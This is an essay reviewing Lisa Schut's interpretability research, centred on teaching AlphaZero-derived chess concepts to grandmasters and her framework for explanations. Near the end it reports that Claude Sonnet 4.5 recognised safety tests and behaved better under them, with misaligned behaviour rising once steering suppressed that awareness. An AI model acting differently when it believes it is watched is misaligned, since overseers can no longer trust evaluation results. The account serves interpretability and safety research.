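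In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks, the strongest pieces, are all pointing at Black's king on the right-hand side of the board. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn there with a rook. On move 37, AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1, on White's own first row (37.Qc1). From there the queen can move up to c4 and put pressure on the left-hand side, where other white pieces will join it. The move looks like a retreat and gives Black time to organise a defence, but the attack on the king cannot break through, and according to AlphaZero's calculations the switch is the only way to keep an advantage. The grandmaster chose the rook capture, judging it White's only way to reach equality.

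Schut and colleagues describe the concept as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They find others harder to put into words. In a puzzle for one of these, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later in one variation. In another puzzle for the same concept, White advances a pawn in front of its own king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from none of four puzzles correct to two of four. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear what the examples have in common.

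The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one described a move as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". But they did not always agree with its choices, and matching AlphaZero does not always mean playing better against people. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, having calculated that the game was a draw anyway and a harder route would not improve the result. A grandmaster called this "Practically definitely a wrong move" because Black could have played on without risk and hoped for a mistake.

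### Did the players learn the concepts?

All four players improved, but four people and about 50 puzzles per phase are very little data. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and calls this statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, eight rises and two falls should give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be significant, but the evidence would be much weaker than the article suggests. A simpler check gives a similar result. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

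A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Even if the improvement is real, the players may have learned something more general than the concepts. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster could have noticed that the answer was often a quiet, surprising move and looked for more of those. The players had also practiced this kind of puzzle for two hours.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" addresses this possibility, arguing that elite players already look for unusual ideas and are less likely to be influenced in this way. In her thesis, Schut says that the study lacked a baseline on a concept the players had not been taught. She adds that the players were used to working with chess engines, and that learning to look for an engine's patterns would be useful in itself.

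The point about experience is reasonable but not decisive, because these players solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first and so had something to learn about AlphaZero's choices. Schut's point about usefulness holds for chess training, but general learning would not show that the vectors had picked out distinct, teachable concepts. The team had already run the necessary comparison with the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have given some grandmasters random positions in Phase 2, or tested each player on an untaught concept as well.

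Puzzle difficulty is another possible explanation. Random allocation prevents a systematic bias towards easier puzzles in Phase 3, but with only four puzzles per concept, one or two easy ones can change the result. The players also studied different concepts, so their scores are hard to compare. The team chose this design to cover more concepts, because they could not know in advance which ones people could learn.

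Some players may have learned more than their scores showed. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their Phase 3 notes but then chose another, which counted as wrong. Schut and her coauthors suggest that these players fell back on familiar strategies. Other puzzles were poor tests because several moves were about equally good.

The wording changed more than the evidence between the 2023 preprint and the 2025 article. In the preprint's abstract, Schut and colleagues call the result "an important first milestone in advancing the frontier of human knowledge". In the article, they drop that phrase, write that the results "suggest" rather than "show" an improvement, and warn that the human test "should only be seen as a proof of concept". They also add the discussion of whether the players had simply learned to look for surprising moves. Yet they still say in the abstract that the study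 shows machine-guided teaching "is possible at the highest human level". "Proof of concept" is the better description, because the study shows that researchers can turn vectors from a superhuman system into lessons that elite players find interesting, and that scores rose after those lessons, but it does not establish that the concepts caused the rise.

Other researchers cannot repeat the whole study because they have no access to AlphaZero or the players' individual answers. But the team published the puzzles from the human test, so someone else could run the missing comparison with new players.

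### What a single AlphaZero misses

The study takes its machine knowledge from one trained AlphaZero, but another training run might have produced different ideas. McGrath's team trained the system four times and looked at Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave about 90% probability to a knight move, and the other two gave almost as much to a pawn move. Human experts consider the two moves about equally good.

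*Diversifying AI* (2023), which Schut wrote with Zahavy and others, used such differences in a league of AlphaZero players. The team trained a single network to play as every member of the league, with an extra input to select the player and a reward for playing differently from the others. They used search to choose the most promising player for a position. The league solved twice as many of the hardest puzzles as the ordinary AlphaZero, and choosing a specialist for each opening made it about 50 rating points stronger. AlphaZero therefore has blind spots too, and a search for machine-unique knowledge across a varied league might find concepts that a single player lacks.

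## Her case for interpretability as a way to learn from AI

In the opening and closing chapters of her thesis, Schut argues that people should use interpretability to learn from AI systems as well as to check them. Her main example is the chess study. A model that diagnoses a disease accurately is useful even if nobody understands it, but a doctor who knew what it relied on might also learn what causes the disease and how it develops, which would help with prevention and treatment. Schut adds that a model doesn't have to outperform people to be worth studying, because one that reasons differently may also offer new ideas. She reports no new experiments in these chapters, so her case depends on her reasoning and on other researchers' results.

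### Judging an explanation by its use

Researchers disagree about what interpretability means. Some say a method is interpretable if its users can predict its results, and others say a person must be able to understand the explanation. Schut declines to pick one definition. She treats interpretability as a tool and judges an explanation by how useful it is for a particular purpose.

For safety work, she puts faithfulness first, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does internally. Developers who want to know whether a model is deceiving them need to find the mechanism it uses, and a plausible story about its behaviour could be worse than no explanation.

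For a scientist looking for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease, the explanation should match what happens in the human body. Schut accepts an explanation that departs somewhat from the model's own calculation if people learn something true about the world from it.

Schut thinks researchers often have to choose between explanations that are faithful to the model and ones that people can understand, because faithful explanations can be hard to follow. Adversarial examples, for instance, show what would change a classifier's decision but mean nothing to a person. A simpler explanation may no longer describe the model.

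Her argument is weakest where nobody can check a discovery independently. Doctors can test a proposed biomarker on new patients, so it matters little how faithfully the explanation that suggested it described the model. But if such a test is impossible or takes decades, the main reason to believe the explanation is that it describes how an accurate model works, and that reason weakens as the explanation becomes less faithful.

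### From a purpose to an explanation

Schut proposes four stages: deciding what the explanation must do, locating the knowledge in the model, verifying that the model uses it, and expressing it in terms people can understand. She concedes that all four are difficult.

The requirements in the first stage depend on the data and the audience. An engineer may be able to use a list of influential neurons, while a doctor needs familiar medical terms. Someone refused a loan needs to know about something they can change, such as how many loans they already have. Aims like fairness or usability are hard to quantify, and researchers who define a property and then invent a metric for it may end up with one that suits their own method. The novelty score in the chess study is open to this objection because the team designed it and then used it to choose concepts.

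Schut usually locates knowledge by comparing a model's internal representations in two settings that differ in one respect, as she did with AlphaZero's chosen and weaker lines. This assumes that a stable concept exists, which she doubts is always true, because two people can understand even "cat" differently and a concept's meaning can shift with context. The right size for a concept is also unclear, since a model might represent a bicycle by its wheels, its tyres or parts of a curve. She suggests replacing the single concept vector $v$ with a function $v(x)$, which gives a different vector for each input $x$. That would capture shifts in meaning, but a flexible enough function could also fit meaningless patterns.

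Schut makes a similar point about probes in an appendix, to explain why the third stage matters. She cites a theorem that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any set of labels for $n$ examples, each described by $d$ numbers. For 1,000 chess positions and the 16,384 numbers in AlphaZero's layer 19, a probe would therefore need only

$$2\times 1{,}000+16{,}384=18{,}384$$

weights to match any labels at all, even random ones. A powerful probe can thus appear to find a concept in a network that has learned nothing.

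The theorem covers only the examples used to fit the probe. A probe fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on new positions, which is why researchers test probes on examples they held back. Simple linear probes also have much less freedom to fit arbitrary labels. Even so, success on new examples shows only that the information is present in the model, and the model may never use it.

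Schut relies on steering to check whether a model uses a concept, but steering can give both false positives and false negatives. Setting one neuron to an unusual value may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, so the resulting behaviour is weak evidence of whether the model normally uses the concept. If steering changes nothing, the concept may still matter, because models can have backup mechanisms that take over. Tom McGrath and others called this the hydra effect in 2023.

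Schut says researchers can sometimes skip this verification when the goal is discovery, since a concept may be useful to people even if the model doesn't use it the way researchers think it does.

The last stage is to put the knowledge in human terms. Schut prefers examples because people learn well from them, but she expects any translation to lose something. A language model may have a useful concept that has no word. Familiar terms can also make a new idea sound like an old one. Schut acknowledges this risk in her own work, where she linked AlphaZero's concepts to known chess concepts. She suggests people may need new vocabularies for what they find in models.

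### Interpretability as hypothesis testing

Since each stage can go wrong, Schut compares the process to hypothesis testing. A researcher starts with a claim about a model, such as "this vector represents an attack on the king", and gathers several pieces of evidence for or against it. A false claim will sometimes pass any one check, but it is less likely to pass several that are at least partly independent.

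Suppose there are three checks and each passes a false finding 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a false finding passes all three is

$$0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.008,$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of false findings share a flaw that none of the checks can detect, such as a bias in the examples behind all of them. Each check could still have an error rate of 20% overall, but slightly more than 10% of false findings would pass all three. The independence of the checks can therefore matter more than their number. In the chess study, both automated filters used the same concept vectors, so a badly chosen vector could have affected both results.

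The number of candidates matters too. Suppose a search produces 1,000 false concepts and 10 real ones, and researchers apply independent checks that each pass 80% of the real ones. About eight false concepts and five real ones would pass every check, so most of the remaining concepts would be false. Schut describes finding meaningful concepts as looking for a needle in a haystack. In such a search, a low error rate is not enough by itself, and researchers also need to estimate how many of their candidates were real to begin with.

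The analogy supports her advice to combine methods, but it also shows that researchers who skip verification in discovery work have one fewer check and depend more on testing the idea in the world.

### Explanations that people can question

Even a true finding is useful for learning only if people can absorb it. Schut wants to learn from models that outperform people through better ideas rather than faster calculation, but the two are hard to tell apart. A person who fails a task in an hour might solve it with unlimited time, and an expert might succeed where most people fail. She also accepts that some of a model's knowledge may be beyond anyone's understanding. To estimate what people could learn, she suggests building models that simulate human learners. These might be a better guide than the earlier versions of AlphaZero used as students in the chess study.

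Schut thinks most explanations are too static because the user gets one explanation of a model's prediction and the exchange ends. The grandmasters, for example, could not try their own moves against AlphaZero. She would let them play a rejected move and see AlphaZero's reply to find out why their idea failed.

She would also let people teach the model. If a diagnostic model gives no weight to a symptom that doctors consider essential, a doctor could object and the model could adjust. This would correct some errors, but the doctor may be wrong, and a model that adjusts too easily could lose the unfamiliar knowledge that made it worth studying. Users may also accept an explanation because it is persuasive, and Schut cites research on people trusting models too much regardless of how good the explanations are. Tests of interactive explanations would need to measure what users can do afterwards,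 as well as whether they were satisfied.

Schut cites her Princeton-linked study of Lichess players, which the thesis lists as ongoing work, as evidence on how people learn. She and her colleagues found that thinking time was linked to improvement. This fits her suggestion that the grandmasters might have learned more without a time limit, though the Lichess players were not learning from an AI's explanations.

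### Her stated views on safety and governance

Safety is one of Schut's reasons for interpretability, along with trust, discovery, accountability and fixing faulty models. She hopes researchers can use interpretability to detect sycophancy, where a model insincerely agrees with its user, and goal misgeneralisation, where a model that did well in training pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. She also cites studies in which explanation methods failed to reveal mislabelled training data or a model's reliance on misleading patterns, and doesn't present interpretability as a guarantee.

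In the appendix, she also suggests that some unsafe mechanisms may exist in a network before training. She bases this on research showing that large random networks contain smaller networks capable of many tasks. Her suggestion is speculative, because such a smaller network may have no effect on what the full model does.

Schut warns that explanations can help attackers find a system's weaknesses and that misleading ones can create false trust. She therefore calls for safeguards and rules on who can access interpretability tools and under what conditions, but does not propose specific rules. She also thinks explanations add little in some low-stakes settings, and that a fairness audit or ordinary testing is sometimes better.

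Schut is also concerned about how AI changes human skills. Chess players now spend time memorising engine-generated ideas and guessing whether an opponent has prepared a position with an engine. She thinks similar changes may happen in other fields and wants people to consider them early.

She does not say in these chapters whether she expects AI to cause a catastrophe, how fast companies should develop it or which laws she would support. Her 2023 Stanford talk with Kim was about the chess study, and she does not appear to have taken a position on these questions in any public interview or essay.

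### Pragmatists and critics

Other researchers also questioned the value of complete explanations in 2025, though none of the work discussed here is a reply to Schut. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July, he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published that December, Nanda (2025) said his team now looked for insights that were true and useful for making advanced AI go well.

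His main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal representations for prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference to make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team. Anthropic's researchers did not need a complete account of the model to learn that the original result was unreliable. Schut's warning about interventions still applies, since the subtraction itself could have caused some of the 8%.

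Nanda and Schut both put usefulness ahead of completeness, but they have different uses in mind. A new chess concept that a grandmaster can learn is a success by Schut's standard, but it would probably count for little by Nanda's unless the work also helped with safety. Nanda is also stricter about checking progress. His team chooses a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and that tracks the larger goal. The team thinks even projects that start from curiosity should face such a test after about two weeks. Proxy tasks partly address Schut's worry about custom-made metrics, because simpler methods can compete on the same task.

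Schut thinks the method should fit the purpose, and Nanda's experience with sparse autoencoders supports this view. Sparse autoencoders re-express a model's internal representations as a small number of active features. Nanda's team found them useful for suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

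Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to the mechanistic approach itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, they argue, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of what the model does, including the rare cases where safety failures often occur. They recommend starting with patterns across many neurons, which researchers can use to monitor and change a model's behaviour.

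Schut's method is closer to this alternative than to the approach they criticise, because her concept vectors are patterns across a whole layer. She also aims to extract particular ideas, so she doesn't need to explain a whole model in a paragraph. But the objection about rare cases matters for teaching too. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder's warning that explanations lead learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. For example, a chess player who has learned from AlphaZero to switch the attack to the other side of the board also has to learn when to keep attacking the king.
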